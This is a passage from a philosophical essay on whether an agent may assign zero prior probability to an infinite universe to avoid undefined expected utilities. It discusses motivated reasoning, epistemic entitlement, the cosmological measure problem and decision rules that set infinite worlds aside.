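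The dogmatist could reduce its losses by choosing probabilities that fall more slowly than 1/t, but this would bring back the infinite expected values it was trying to avoid. If every year is worth the same amount, heaven's expected value is already infinite at 1/t, as it was under the exact leverage penalty, so the probabilities have to fall faster. At 1/t², for example, the expected length is 2 years, and the dogmatist always gives the next doubling only a 1/4 chance. If the chance of another doubling never fell below 1/2, the expected length would be infinite. So a dogmatist who wants finite expected values must keep betting against heaven lasting twice as long, no matter how long it has already lasted.

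A dogmatist who excludes the infinite therefore loses no predictions about distant space, but does lose some about an open-ended future. Perhaps this loss matters little, since none of us expects to spend a million years in heaven.

A different objection applies even where the predictions are the same. Among hypotheses that fit the data, scientists consider simpler ones more probable, and flat infinite space is about as simple as a space can be. To describe a hypertorus, we also have to say how its sides join up and how long they are. If this takes 20 extra binary digits, a prior that favours short descriptions will make that hypertorus about a million times less probable than infinite space. There are also about a million strings of 20 digits, so finite spaces could still be fairly probable as a group. But it would be strange to give some probability to each of these arbitrary sizes and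 none to infinite space, which doesn't need an arbitrary size.

Ryan thinks simplicity favors a finite universe instead, since we might count a theory as simpler if it says that fewer things exist. Ryan admits that finite flat models have more complicated mathematics, and that we could ask why space has one particular shape and size, but thinks avoiding infinite space and matter is worth the extra complexity.

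It isn't obvious which kind of simplicity should count for more. Philosophers usually care more about the number of *kinds* of thing in a theory than about the number of things, and astronomers didn't count the billions of extra galaxies in the modern picture of the universe against it. That favours infinite space, though not decisively. Someone who sides with Ryan has a respectable reason to think the universe is probably finite. But preferring one of two models that fit the data equally well is no reason to give the other a probability of zero.

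## Is choosing the prior this way motivated reasoning?

Neither astronomy nor a preference for simple theories justifies giving an infinite universe a probability of exactly zero. The dogmatist's remaining reason is practical, because an agent with any other prior may be unable to rank its options. Critics call choosing a prior for this reason motivated reasoning.

### What the charge is

In ordinary motivated reasoning, people believe something because they want it to be true, and they usually hide this from themselves. For example, a smoker might decide that the studies linking smoking to cancer are flawed. But dogmatists openly admit that they reject infinite worlds so that they can still make decisions. The charge is that this motive gives them no reason to think that infinite worlds don't exist.

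Suppose two astronomers have the same evidence and agree about which theories are simple. The first has a utility function that assigns a number to every world, including infinite ones, and she thinks the universe has a 0.5 chance of being infinite. The second values a world by adding up the lives in it without limit. His values are undefined in an infinite universe, so he gives it a probability of 0. If he adopted the first astronomer's values, his probability would have to rise from 0 to 0.5, even though he had learned nothing new about the universe.

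Philosophers discuss a similar case in the theory of moral judgement. As Bugeja describes it, Edgar's teachers tell him that if lying is wrong, liars will be punished in the afterlife. He later becomes convinced that lying is wrong, and infers that liars will be punished. Cian Dorr points out that this inference could be quite rational. But some philosophers think moral judgements are more like desires than beliefs. If they are right, Edgar changed his mind about the afterlife because his desires changed, which is close to wishful thinking. Dorr uses the case to argue against their view. The second astronomer is in a worse position than Edgar, because a change in his values really would be his only reason for changing his mind about the universe.

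Every prior is chosen without evidence, so the charge of motivated reasoning must rest on more than the dogmatist's lack of it. Suppose reasonable people could give an infinite universe any prior between 0.01 and 0.9. An agent that picked 0.01 because it made some calculation easier would be doing nothing wrong. But a practical advantage can't make a prior outside that range reasonable, and the dogmatist needs a prior of zero. If rationality requires only coherence, there is no such range and the charge fails. Karnofsky's attempt to base a sceptical prior on life experience would also avoid the charge, but it is hard to see what we could learn about infinite value from everyday experience.

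### Evidence and advantage

Evidentialism is the view that what we ought to believe depends only on our evidence. In 1877, the mathematician W. K. Clifford argued that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. The philosopher William James replied in 1896 that our feelings may sometimes decide what we believe. James allowed this only when the evidence can't settle the question and the choice is live, momentous and forced. A choice is forced when we can't avoid it by waiting.

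Most people agree with Clifford about simple cases. Enoch and Schechter, in *How Are Basic Belief-Forming Methods Justified?*, imagine someone offering you a large sum of money to believe a claim. The offer gives you a practical reason to believe the claim but doesn't make it more credible. Hájek and Jackson make the same distinction about Pascal's wager. The wager might show that it is practically rational to wager for God without showing that it is epistemically rational, meaning rational for someone who wants to believe truths and avoid errors. Like Pascal, the dogmatist has practical reasons, but they favour disbelieving in a source of infinite value rather than believing in one.

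Choosing whether to believe the universe is infinite isn't forced in James's sense. When the evidence doesn't favor either answer, we can give both a middling probability, and we can often decide what to do without settling the question. So a dogmatist can't rely on James's argument, even though astronomers may never find out whether the universe is infinite.

Immanuel Kant offers the dogmatist a better model. Kant thought that morality requires us to pursue a world in which people are happy in proportion to their virtue. This goal, he thought, is attainable only if God exists and the soul is immortal, so we have to assume both for practical purposes, even though nobody can prove either. He starts from what we have to do, rather than what we want, and asks what we must assume in order to do it. The dogmatist could similarly argue that we have to make decisions and can't do so unless we assume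 there are no infinite worlds. This argument is more respectable than wishful thinking if the assumption really is necessary.

### The argument that we have nothing to lose

The 2023 Effective Altruism Forum post that asked what was wrong with dogmatism also outlined a defence of it along these lines:

1. We should maximize expected utility. The post cites the axioms of the decision theorists John von Neumann and Leonard Savage.
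2. Utility should have no upper limit, at least in ethics. Helping 2N people is twice as good as giving the same help to N people.
3. If any available act has infinite expected utility, deciding by expected utility becomes practically impossible.
4. We should therefore adopt a prior that penalizes large utilities, because this is the only way to rule out such acts.
5. If this prior is a good model of the world, we make good decisions. If it isn't, "we were always doomed anyway".

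The penalty in step 4 has to cover huge finite utilities as well as infinite ones, because finite payoffs alone can produce an infinite expectation, as in the St Petersburg game.

Someone who accepts step 2 can't rely on Savage for step 1, because Savage's full set of axioms implies that utility is bounded. In the discussion below the post, its defender quoted Savage's remark that we might reasonably assume that no act has infinite utility, which Savage thought would amount to assuming bounded utility. The defender proposed restricting the probabilities instead. That may be a sensible repair, but then Savage's theorem no longer supports the argument.

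Step 4 is too strong because bounding utility, or changing how the agent combines utilities with probabilities, might also work. An agent that finds the dogmatic prior unreasonable could therefore give up a different premise.

Step 5 is a dominance argument. One option dominates another if it does better in some situations and no worse in any.

| | The dogmatic prior is a good model | It is a bad model |
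|---|---|---|
| Adopt it | Good decisions | Doomed |
| Don't adopt it | No way to decide | Doomed |

### The parallel with Occam's razor

The post compares this with an argument for Occam's razor, the principle that simpler hypotheses are more probable before we look at any evidence. Suppose a coin lands heads 99 times in a row. If we began by treating all 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of 100 tosses as equally probable, two sequences remain, one ending in heads and one in tails. These are still equally probable, so we have learned nothing about the next toss.

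To learn anything, we have to favour some patterns from the start. If we assume that a coin has a fixed bias, and treat every bias as equally probable, then after 99 heads in a row the chance of another is 100/101, or about 99%. But this assumption may be too narrow, since each toss might instead have a 99.9% chance of matching the one before. We can use Occam's razor to assign priors to all such rules, giving simpler rules more probability.

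We can't justify Occam's razor by saying that simple theories have worked well so far, because that assumes that what worked in the past will go on working. The post suggests a different defence. We want our decisions to respond to the world, so we need to be able to learn, and we can learn only if something like Occam's razor is true. We should therefore adopt priors that fit it, and if they turn out to model the world badly, we were doomed anyway. Nearly everyone accepts Occam's razor, so if this is the best defence of it, we can't object to dogmatism just because dogmatism is defended in the same way.

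### A razor with an exception

One commenter replied that many other assumptions would let us learn too. We could give any complicated hypothesis a prior of 0.5 and use Occam's razor for everything else. The hypothesis might be that the laws of nature will stay the same until 2100, when every coin will start to land tails. Until then, we would learn about the world almost as well as we do now. So if only its usefulness supports Occam's razor, we have little reason to prefer it to this odd version. The post's defender admitted having no good reply and knowing no better justification for the razor.

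This objection is stronger against dogmatism than against Occam's razor. Infinite flat space is one of our simplest models of the universe, so an agent that favours simple hypotheses but gives this one zero probability is making an exception to Occam's razor. It can't defend the exception by appealing to our need for the razor, because the razor alone would give infinite space a fairly high prior.

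Evidence can also correct a badly chosen razor. Someone who gave the coin hypothesis a prior of 0.5 would give it up in 2100, as soon as a coin landed heads. If two agents use slightly different versions of Occam's razor but both give the true hypothesis a positive probability, enough evidence will usually bring them closer together. No evidence can bring a dogmatist closer to someone who gives an infinite universe a positive probability.

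The two assumptions aren't equally necessary either. Without something like Occam's razor, we couldn't learn anything from experience. But an agent that is undecided about the size of the universe can still learn about coins, medicines and stars, and it has trouble only when it tries to add up value.

### What a dominance argument can justify

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach defended induction, the practice of expecting observed patterns to continue, in much the same way. He argued that if any method of prediction works, induction does, so we lose nothing by using it. He didn't try to show that nature is regular. He compared us to a blind man lost in the mountains who feels his way along a path with a stick. The man doesn't know where the path goes, but following it is his only chance of getting out.

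Wright (2004), in *Warrant for Nothing*, asks what someone in this position may believe. In one example, Robinson Crusoe is starving on an island where the only food is a strange fruit, and he has no evidence that it is safe. He should still eat it, because he will die if he doesn't, but this doesn't seem to give him a reason to *believe* that it is safe.

In a second example, you are about to board a plane when an insurance company offers you a free policy. Taking it is a dominant choice, since it costs you nothing and would help your family if the plane crashed. But taking it doesn't mean you accept that the plane will crash. Wright concludes that to accept a claim, in the sense that matters here, you must at least not disbelieve it, and you must generally reason and choose as someone who believes it would. By this standard, a person who thinks the universe is probably infinite can't accept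 that it is finite, however useful that would be.

Wright's *On Epistemic Entitlement (II)* (2014) gives the example of needing to measure a table when you have no idea whether your only tape measure is accurate. You are allowed to use it and treat the result as a working assumption, but not to be confident in the result while you remain undecided about the tape measure.

The same limit applies to the "nothing to lose" argument. At most, it supports making decisions as if the universe were finite. An agent could do this while thinking that the universe has a 0.5 chance of being infinite, so the argument doesn't give dogmatists the reason they want for being certain that it is finite.

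Wright later came to think that Reichenbach's approach could justify more than a working assumption if we apply it to trusting induction rather than just using it. If trust does better when nature is regular and no worse when it isn't, then trust is rational. It doesn't matter that we can't simply decide to trust something, because Wright is asking whether our trust in induction is rational, not whether we chose it.

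A dogmatist could defend certainty that the universe is finite in the same way, by comparing it with being undecided, but certainty does no better than the working assumption that the universe is finite. If the universe is finite, both lead the agent to save ten people rather than one. If it is infinite, the working assumption is safer, because the agent can drop it when evidence comes in. Trust in induction has an extra benefit because we want to believe our predictions as well as act on them, whereas the dogmatist only wants to make decisions.

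### Can we be entitled to assume a finite universe?

Wright uses these arguments to support a broader idea he calls *entitlement*, a right to trust a claim without evidence for it. He thinks we may be entitled to trust very general claims, such as that there is a material world or that nature is fairly regular. If we doubted that nature is regular, no observed pattern would give us a reason to expect anything, so we couldn't investigate whether nature is regular without already assuming that it is.

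"The universe is finite" is different, because we can doubt it and still trust a radio telescope completely. Doubting that the telescope works would mean doubting its results as well. Pedersen, in *Entitlements, good and bad*, also explains that on one of Wright's versions of entitlement, we may trust a claim of the right kind provided that we have no sufficient reason to think it false. Evidence can therefore remove the entitlement, so it would not support a prior that stays fixed whatever we learn. Bostrom, for one, thinks we already have good reason to believe that the universe is infinite.

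Philosophers also disagree about entitlement itself. Pedersen (2009), in *Entitlement, value and rationality*, asks whether it is an epistemic right, since it doesn't seem to rest on epistemic reasons. Moretti, in *Problems for Wright's entitlement theory*, doubts that Reichenbach's kind of reasoning gives us entitlements. *On Epistemic Alchemy* warns that Wright's theory makes it too easy to turn a mere right to accept a claim into a justification for believing it. The dogmatist would need to go much further and turn a right to assume that the universe is finite into complete certainty that it is.

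### Methods we can't do without

Enoch and Schechter go further than Reichenbach and think that practical need can sometimes make a way of forming beliefs *epistemically* justified. The need must come from a project that rationality requires us to pursue, such as explaining the world or deciding what to do. We must be able to succeed in that project by using the method, and have no realistic way to succeed if the method doesn't work. They use this to justify inference to the best explanation, which means believing the hypothesis that best explains what we have observed.

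Enoch and Schechter count deciding what to do as an obligatory project, which seems to help the dogmatist, but their account covers only *basic* methods, the ones we use without support from any others. Suppose someone threatens to make you misperceive the world unless you start forming beliefs in some silly way. Enoch and Schechter agree that you have a practical reason to give in. But they deny that your new beliefs would be epistemically justified, because you would have reached the method by reasoning from its advantages, so it wouldn't be basic. A person who adopts a dogmatic prior after studying the problems of infinite value has reached it the same way. An agent that had the prior from the beginning might escape this objection, but it would be odd if an agent could be justified in having a prior only until it considered the argument for it.

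Reichenbach's argument also had the well-known flaw that it supports infinitely many rival rules of prediction just as well as the one he favoured. Enoch and Schechter don't think such rivals undermine their own account. A slightly different version of inference to the best explanation would probably succeed or fail along with ours, so it does no harm if both are justified at first. A very different rule, such as always believing the third-worst explanation, wouldn't succeed.

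There are also many possible dogmatic priors, and they can lead to different choices. One might exclude every world with more than 10¹⁰⁰ people, and another every world with more than 10²⁰⁰. Both keep expected utilities finite, but an agent with the second could care far more about a tiny chance of affecting 10¹⁵⁰ people. Similarly, when an agent had to choose between a guaranteed payoff of 10 and a gamble with unlimited payoffs, and its prior penalised larger payoffs by making them less probable, a small change in the steepness of the penalty reversed the right choice. The need to make decisions is not a reason to prefer any one of these priors over the others.

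### Would we be doomed anyway?

Even in an infinite world, some choices are clearly better than others. Saving ten people, for example, is better than saving only one of those ten. So the "nothing to lose" argument rests on a mistaken assumption, that what we do doesn't matter if the world is infinite. Even a dogmatist can act well in an infinite world, because the dogmatist also saves the ten, though for the wrong reasons.

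But a dogmatist can also do much worse than other agents there. Suppose a doctor has two drugs for a patient. The first gives the patient 50 more healthy years. The second gives 10 more healthy years if every life has to end, and an endless healthy life if some lives can go on forever. The patient lives in a world with infinitely many other people, happy and miserable, whom the drugs don't affect.

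| | Every life has to end | Endless lives are possible |
|---|---|---|
| First drug | 50 years | 50 years |
| Second drug | 10 years | Endless healthy life |

If endless lives are possible, the world's total value is undefined whichever drug the doctor prescribes. Yet the second drug is better for the patient and worse for nobody. A dogmatic doctor therefore does have something to lose, because she prescribes the first drug whatever the evidence, while an open-minded doctor could learn to prescribe the second.

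This example also makes it harder to defend dogmatism with Enoch and Schechter's account, which requires the dogmatic prior to let us decide well if any method does. Their account counts only realistic possibilities, so a dogmatist might say that endless lives are too far-fetched to matter. That could be right about drugs, but it is less clear about the long-term future, where our descendants might be able to create value without end.

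Askell's result that comparable pairs of infinite worlds are extremely rare somewhat supports the dogmatist. If we usually can't rank the outcomes of our choices in an infinite world, we usually have nothing to lose there. But the doctor's two outcomes are almost identical, which makes them much easier to compare than two infinite worlds picked at random. How often real choices are like this depends on how far their effects spread.

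### From ethics to cosmology

In *Why I am happy to reject the possibility of infinite worlds*, Grilo (2022) uses ethical premises to draw a conclusion about the nature of the universe. Grilo starts from Askell's result that five axioms can't all be true if infinite worlds are possible: Pareto, Transitivity, Qualitativeness, the Permutation Principle, and the claim that comparable pairs of infinite worlds are not incredibly rare. Grilo can't see how any of these could be false, and so rejects the possibility of infinite worlds.

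Grilo has other reasons. One is that infinity is unintuitive, because an infinite collection can be the same size as a part of itself. Another, much like Ellis's, is that no measurement could reveal an infinite quantity. Grilo compares infinity with a needlessly wide hypothesis about body weight. A range of 10 grams to 100 tonnes already covers all our data on adult humans, so a wider range would cover nothing more. But the data can't give us reason to favour a large enough finite number over infinity either, so much of Grilo's case depends on the ethical axioms.

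One critic objected that the axioms are moral claims, so using them to rule out infinite worlds looks like motivated reasoning. But Edgar's inference shows that a moral claim can support a factual one when something connects the two. Edgar accepts the connection because his teachers told him about it, while Grilo has a proof of the connection in his case.

The proof can be used equally well to argue against the axioms. Since the axioms and the possibility of infinite worlds can't both be true, an agent's credences in them can't add up to more than 1. Someone who is 95% sure of the axioms can give infinite worlds at most 5%, but someone who is 90% sure that infinite worlds are possible can give the axioms at most 10%. Nothing in the proof determines which credence to start from. Even someone who starts from the axioms must be certain of all five to give infinite worlds zero probability.

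We have good reasons to be less sure of the axioms. Our moral intuitions come from experience with finite numbers of people, and finite versions of the axioms would fit that experience just as well. Physicists also have consistent models in which space is infinite.

Grilo's argument also requires infinite worlds to be *impossible*, which is a much stronger claim than that our universe is finite. Askell's axioms are about how possible worlds compare, and infinite worlds would still be possible in the relevant sense even if astronomers proved that space is finite. So cosmology can't resolve the conflict between the axioms, and it would be surprising if the axioms could show that a consistent physical model describes an impossible world.

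### Where am I in an infinite world?

The dogmatist would have a better defence if infinite worlds were defective for a reason unrelated to values. The *measure problem* in cosmology is a candidate.

To test a theory, we need to know how probable our observations would be if it were true. Suppose a theory predicts a universe with 1,000 observers, 900 of whom see a red sky. If we know nothing else about which observers we are, the theory gives us a 0.9 chance of seeing red. Now suppose another theory predicts infinitely many observers who see red and infinitely many who see blue. The share who see red is infinity divided by infinity, which is undefined. As with the sum of happy and miserable lives, we can get different answers by counting in different orders.

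The problem is most serious for eternal inflation, in which new pocket universes form ever faster. In a simplified version, the number of new pockets doubles every billion years. Each pocket contains one observer when it is 1 billion years old and another when it is 11 billion years old. What share of observers live in old pockets?

| How we count | Share in old pockets |
|---|---|
| One pocket at a time | 1/2 |
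| Everyone who has lived by a certain date, with later and later dates | about 1/1,025 |

The second answer is so low because, at any given time, most pockets are young. At any late date, about 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many pockets have reached the age of 1 billion years as have reached 11 billion. Finding ourselves in an old pocket could be what the theory predicts or strong evidence against it, depending on how we count. Tegmark regards the measure problem as a crisis for physics and suspects that the assumption of infinity causes it.

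An undefined probability can spread just as an undefined utility does. To update on an observation, an agent divides by the observation's total probability, which is a weighted sum over every hypothesis. If one hypothesis with a positive prior gives the observation no defined probability, the sum is undefined, and so are the agent's new credences in *all* its hypotheses. The agent could then justify excluding this hypothesis because it otherwise couldn't learn. This reason is much closer to the case for Occam's razor, and it doesn't depend on what the agent values, so both astronomers could accept it.

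But this defence doesn't cover all the cases the dogmatist is worried about. In an infinite universe where matter and observers are spread evenly, we can count the observers inside a sphere and let the sphere grow. The share who see red will approach the same number wherever we put the centre. Counting by distance is an extra assumption, but a natural one, and it gives our observations a probability. It still doesn't give the world a total value if happiness and misery both grow without limit. A simpler example is a world with infinitely many people who all have the same happy experiences. Each can predict perfectly what they will see, though the total value of their lives is infinite.

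The measure problem also gives us no reason to reject the Pasadena game, Wilkinson's model of a finite future whose expected value is undefined, or an endless life for one person who can keep track of the date. All three cause trouble for expected utility, but none makes it unclear who or where the agent is.

Even for eternal inflation, cosmologists usually look for a better way of counting. Each proposal makes different predictions, and cosmologists reject the ones whose predictions are badly wrong. They treat the theory as unfinished rather than false. An agent might reasonably set an unfinished theory aside until someone completes it, but it shouldn't be certain that nobody will.

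### Hájek's dilemma

Hájek described the choice as a dilemma in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. If you give a tiny positive probability to someone offering you a genuine St Petersburg game, almost everything you do has infinite expected utility, which seems *practically* irrational. If you give it zero, you treat it as impossible when your evidence isn't that decisive, which seems *theoretically* irrational.

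For everyday decisions, such as whether to have Chinese food or pizza, Hájek chose the second side: "for practical purposes, I think you have to be dogmatic". But he doesn't think this solves the underlying problem. He told a story about the physicist Richard Feynman, who heard of a theorem that lets you cut up an orange and reassemble the pieces into two oranges, each as big as the original. Feynman bet that it was false. When someone explained that the cuts would have to be infinitely precise, he complained that he had thought they meant a real orange. Hájek sympathizes, but thinks the theorem should still make us worry about our theory of volume. Similarly, he thinks the St Petersburg game shows that something is wrong with decision theory, even if nobody will ever offer it to us.

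Hájek also mentioned a statistician's suggestion that we should sometimes leave strange possibilities out of our model rather than give them any probability, even zero. This differs from dogmatism, because someone who leaves the St Petersburg game out of a decision about dinner doesn't have to believe that nobody will ever offer the game.

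## Ignoring such worlds in decisions without disbelieving in them

Someone planning a picnic can leave earthquakes out of the plan without being certain that none will happen. An agent could treat infinite worlds the same way. It would keep whatever credence in them the evidence supports, but compare its options as if they weren't real. Its beliefs about cosmology would then depend only on evidence, so nobody could accuse it of motivated reasoning.

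### The conditional rule

Let D be the proposition that the agent's utility function assigns a value to the actual world. Under the conditional rule, the agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility given D. In the choice between saving ten people (act A) and saving one (act B), the agent keeps its credence of 0.01 in the infinite world but scores A at 10 and B at 1, so it saves the ten.

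Bostrom gives an argument for a rule of this kind. Suppose that no act is better than another in an infinite world. In a finite world, feeding the starving is better than committing genocide. Feeding the starving is therefore better in one case and no worse in the other, which seems a good enough reason to do it. Ross argued similarly that we can set nihilism aside, and MacAskill's objection that such reasoning can lead to cycles applies here too. Cycles can arise, for example, when there are three equally probable states and each of three acts lacks a value in a different one.

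| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act P | undefined | 0 | 1 |
| Act Q | 1 | undefined | 0 |
| Act R | 0 | 1 | undefined |

State 3 is the only state where P and Q both have values, and P is better there. Q and R can be compared only in state 1, where Q is better, and R and P only in state 2, where R is better. An agent that compares the acts two at a time therefore prefers P to Q, Q to R, and R to P. It could instead ignore every state in which any available act lacks a value, but here that would leave no states. The conditional rule works best when every act is undefined in the same worlds, as when the agent's only problem is that the universe may be infinite.

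It also matters whether the agent can affect the size of the world. Suppose act C has a 0.5 chance of creating an infinite world and otherwise saves twelve people. Given D, C is worth 12 and beats A. But if the agent drops the undefined terms from its sums, A is worth 9.9 and C only 0.5 × 12 = 6. Dropping the terms treats an infinite world as worth 0, while conditioning on D treats it as worth the average of the act's other outcomes. Neither figure comes from the agent's utility function. Most acts don't change the size of the world, and both methods rank those acts the same way.

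The rule doesn't help when every outcome has a value but the expectation is undefined. For example, the Pasadena game and Wilkinson's model of a finite future both fall within D. To deal with these, the agent would have to ignore some hypotheses whose outcomes it can value, and it would need a way to decide which.

Bostrom also worries about resting ethics on the finite case. Suppose evidence for an infinite universe lowers the agent's credence in a finite one to one in a million. The agent still saves the ten, but only because of that chance. Bostrom asks, "Could the wrongness of genocide really dangle on such a dainty thread?" If the agent ever became certain that the universe was infinite, it could not use the conditional rule to decide what to do.

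### The same choices as a zero prior

An agent that merely ignores infinite worlds in every choice will bet on what a telescope will show in the same way as an agent that gives them a zero prior. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.5 in an infinite universe, and a signal has probability 0.8 if the universe is infinite and 0.2 if it is finite. The agent thinks the signal has a probability of (0.5 × 0.8) + (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.5. But it compares bets as if the universe were finite, so it assigns a value of only 20 cents to a ticket that pays $1 if the signal appears. It will sell such tickets for 21 cents, even though it expects to pay out an average of 50 cents on each.

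The two agents also keep making the same choices after they see new evidence. If the signal appears, the ignoring agent raises its credence in an infinite universe to 0.8, but its decisions still depend only on the relative probabilities of the finite worlds. The evidence changes those relative probabilities in the same way for an agent that started with zero credence in infinite worlds.

The agents differ in what they believe and in what happens if their values change. Suppose somebody finds a satisfactory way to value infinite worlds, and both agents adopt it. The ignoring agent can immediately use its credence of 0.8, while the other is stuck with a credence of 0.

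The conditional rule leads to the same choices as a single fixed prior, so the agent can't be led into a series of trades that each seem good but together are certain to lose money. It loses this protection if it ignores infinite worlds only while they seem improbable. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) describes a similar problem for people who set aside whatever they know to be false before maximizing expected utility.

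In Kosonen's example, ticket A pays a large prize if you guess all seven lottery numbers, and ticket B pays a modest one if you guess at least five. You hold B. You know that A will win nothing, but you don't know this about B. You also know that if you get five numbers right, someone will offer to swap your ticket for A. By then you would no longer know that A was worthless, so you would accept. Given what you know now, the swap looks like a bad trade, so you pay a small fee to prevent the offer. But you could have kept B for free by refusing to swap.

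An agent that plans to take infinite worlds seriously after a strong enough signal faces a similar problem. It may accept a loss now to prevent choices it expects to make later. It must therefore either ignore infinite worlds no matter what it learns or leave itself open to bad trades of this kind.

### Null events

Savage's version of expected utility theory derives an agent's probabilities from its preferences. An event is *null* for an agent if the agent is indifferent between any two acts that differ only in their consequences if the event happens. The theory assigns null events probability 0 and every other event a probability above 0.

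"The universe is infinite" is a null event both for the agent that ignores infinite worlds and for the agent that disbelieves in them. Savage's method would therefore assign it a probability of 0 for both agents, even though the ignoring agent's credence in it is 0.5.

But people can be indifferent to what happens if an event occurs without thinking the event impossible. Suppose a woman has no heirs and doesn't care what happens to her money after her death. She would pay nothing for a ticket that pays a million dollars if she dies tonight. This doesn't mean she thinks she is certain to survive until morning.

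This is an extreme case of a general difficulty. When the utility of a consequence can depend on the state of the world, choices reveal only the product of probability and utility. The statistician Herman Rubin drew attention to this problem in 1987, and Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane examined it in detail in 1990.

Suppose you may be about to inherit a fortune, and you would pay at most 20 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if you inherit. You might think the inheritance has a probability of 0.2, or you might think it is much more likely but that an extra dollar will hardly matter to you once you are rich.

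| Probability that you inherit | Utility of $1 if you don't | Utility of $1 if you do | Probability × utility if you don't | Probability × utility if you do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The last two columns are the same in every row, and they determine every bet you would accept. A dollar you receive whatever happens is worth 0.8 + 0.2 = 1, and a ticket on the inheritance is worth 0.2, so its fair price is 20 cents in all three cases. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) explains that, in general, when there are two states, any probability strictly between 0 and 1 fits the same choices as long as we adjust the utilities to match.

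That result assumes that more money is always better, whichever state is real. If an agent's utility can be flat in a state, meaning that every outcome there is equally good to it, then we can't even tell from its choices whether it gives that state zero probability. The probability times the difference in utility between outcomes is 0 whether the probability is 0, or the probability is 0.5 and the utility is flat.

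Savage avoids the problem by assuming that a given consequence is equally good in every state. But *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* points out that this assumption doesn't follow from Savage's axioms and has no "behavioral content". *The shape of incomplete preferences* says that scaling utilities up or down by state would have "exactly the same effects as beliefs".

Philosophers and economists disagree about what to conclude. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) describes an early view on which we shouldn't talk about an agent's actual beliefs, because we can observe only its preferences. The paper itself offers a way to identify those beliefs. *Realism and representations in decision theory* also takes beliefs to be real, and argues that two descriptions of an agent can fit the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent. On a realist view like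 this, ignoring infinite worlds and disbelieving in them are different states of mind, whereas they are the same state if only preferences count.

### Jeffrey's alternative

Richard Jeffrey's decision theory treats probability zero differently. It assigns a *desirability* to propositions, including propositions about what the agent does, rather than ranking acts by their consequences in each state. A proposition's desirability is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities given that it is true. If a proposition has probability 0, calculating these weights would mean dividing by 0, so Jeffrey leaves its desirability undefined.

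For an agent with a zero prior, then, "the universe is infinite" has no desirability, so the agent can't assess whether it would be good news. The zero prior does keep infinite worlds from affecting its decisions, and the agent doesn't need a convention for multiplying zero by something undefined, because the theory never requires that calculation.

The agent that only ignores infinite worlds gives them a positive probability, so Jeffrey's theory requires them to have a desirability. The agent's utility function doesn't give them one, so every proposition that might be true in an infinite world also has no defined desirability. The agent can still follow the conditional rule by comparing "I do A and the universe is finite" with "I do B and the universe is finite", which both have defined desirabilities. But in Jeffrey's theory the agent compares "I do A" with "I do B", so it has to add the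 conditional rule as an extra principle.

### Probability as a description of choice

Some dogmatists accept that there is no difference between ignoring infinite worlds and giving them a zero prior. They think a probability only describes how someone will choose. On this view, saying that rain is more probable than snow means that you would rather receive a prize if it rains than the same prize if it snows. Giving an infinite world probability 0 then just means that you won't let it affect your choices. You aren't claiming to be certain that the universe is finite, so you aren't being overconfident.

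If this is right, it answers the charge of motivated reasoning, because a policy about bets can be useful or harmful but can't be unsupported by the evidence in the way a belief can. But the probabilities can then no longer help the agent decide. An agent choosing whether to fund malaria nets or a new vaccine needs to know how likely each is to work. If its probabilities merely describe what it is going to choose, it doesn't have them until it has chosen.

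A dogmatist can reply that the agent starts with a prior and updates it on evidence, like any Bayesian. Its probabilities describe its choices, but they also have to obey the probability axioms and Bayes' theorem, so the agent can use some of its choices to work out what the others should be. For example, how it would bet on the vaccine after a successful trial follows from how it was already willing to bet on the vaccine and the trial together.

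This reply explains how an agent can keep its choices consistent, but many foolish policies are consistent too. Suppose someone begins with a very strong prior that a coin lands heads nine times in ten. After a thousand tosses, about half of them heads, this person still bets heavily on heads. The bets break no axiom. Most of us would object that the evidence doesn't support such confidence, but the dogmatist can no longer make that objection. If the dogmatist does appeal to evidence about coins and vaccines, we can ask why evidence shouldn't also count when the question is the size of the universe.

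The results about state-dependent utility raise another difficulty for the dogmatist. If an agent never lets infinite worlds affect its choices, we can describe it as giving them probability 0, or as giving them probability 0.5 and not caring what happens in them. Both descriptions fit everything it does. So if probabilities only describe choices, the dogmatist can't say that 0 is the agent's real probability, only that it is a convenient one.

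The dogmatist might point out that Bayesians often defend conditionalization on practical grounds, by showing that anyone who updates differently can end up with a set of bets that is sure to lose. If practical losses can support a rule about beliefs, perhaps the trouble that infinite value causes can support a zero prior. Kosonen answers that the losses can be read as a symptom of inconsistency rather than as a reason to change one's beliefs, since the bettor values the same transaction in two different ways. Kosonen finds it hard to see why trouble with infinite value would also be a symptom of inconsistent beliefs. An agent that thinks the universe may be infinite doesn't seem to contradict itself.

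### Harms that no longer count

Ignoring infinite worlds makes the agent indifferent to anything that happens only in them. Suppose someone who knows how big the universe is offers the agent a button. Pressing it gives the agent one cent if the universe is finite and tortures a million people on Earth if the universe is infinite. The agent presses the button, because given D it gains a cent and harms nobody. For the same reason, an agent holding a ticket that pays a billion dollars to charity if the universe is infinite would sell it for one cent.

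A dogmatist who gives infinite worlds zero probability would also press the button, but would be certain that nobody will be hurt. An agent that only ignores those worlds in its decisions may press it while believing there is a 0.5 chance that a million people will be tortured. This looks worse than the dogmatist's mistake because the agent takes the risk knowingly.

Expected utility theory has a milder version of this problem with any event of probability zero. Kosonen discusses a case from Hájek in which someone tosses a fair coin infinitely many times. If every toss lands heads, prospect A sends you to heaven and prospect B sends you to hell. Otherwise, nothing happens under either prospect. All heads has probability 0, so both prospects have the same expected utility, even though A is better than B if every toss lands heads and is never worse.

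An event can have probability 0 without being a single strange sequence. In a fair lottery over all the natural numbers, a thousand tickets give you a probability of 0 of winning. If the prize is a million dollars, the tickets have an expected value of 0, the same as having no tickets, though surely you would rather have them.

When Savage presented the theory in Paris in 1952, the economist Kenneth Arrow raised the related difficulty that people may strictly prefer a bet on an event of probability zero to a bet on only part of that event. Karni (2010) calls this a red herring, at least for those who study only preferences that choices could reveal, and traces it to technical features of Savage's model. That may be a fair answer about infinitely long sequences of tosses, which nobody will ever observe, but it doesn't help with the button, where the agent thinks the harm has a 0.5 chance of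 happening.

### Using ignored worlds to break ties

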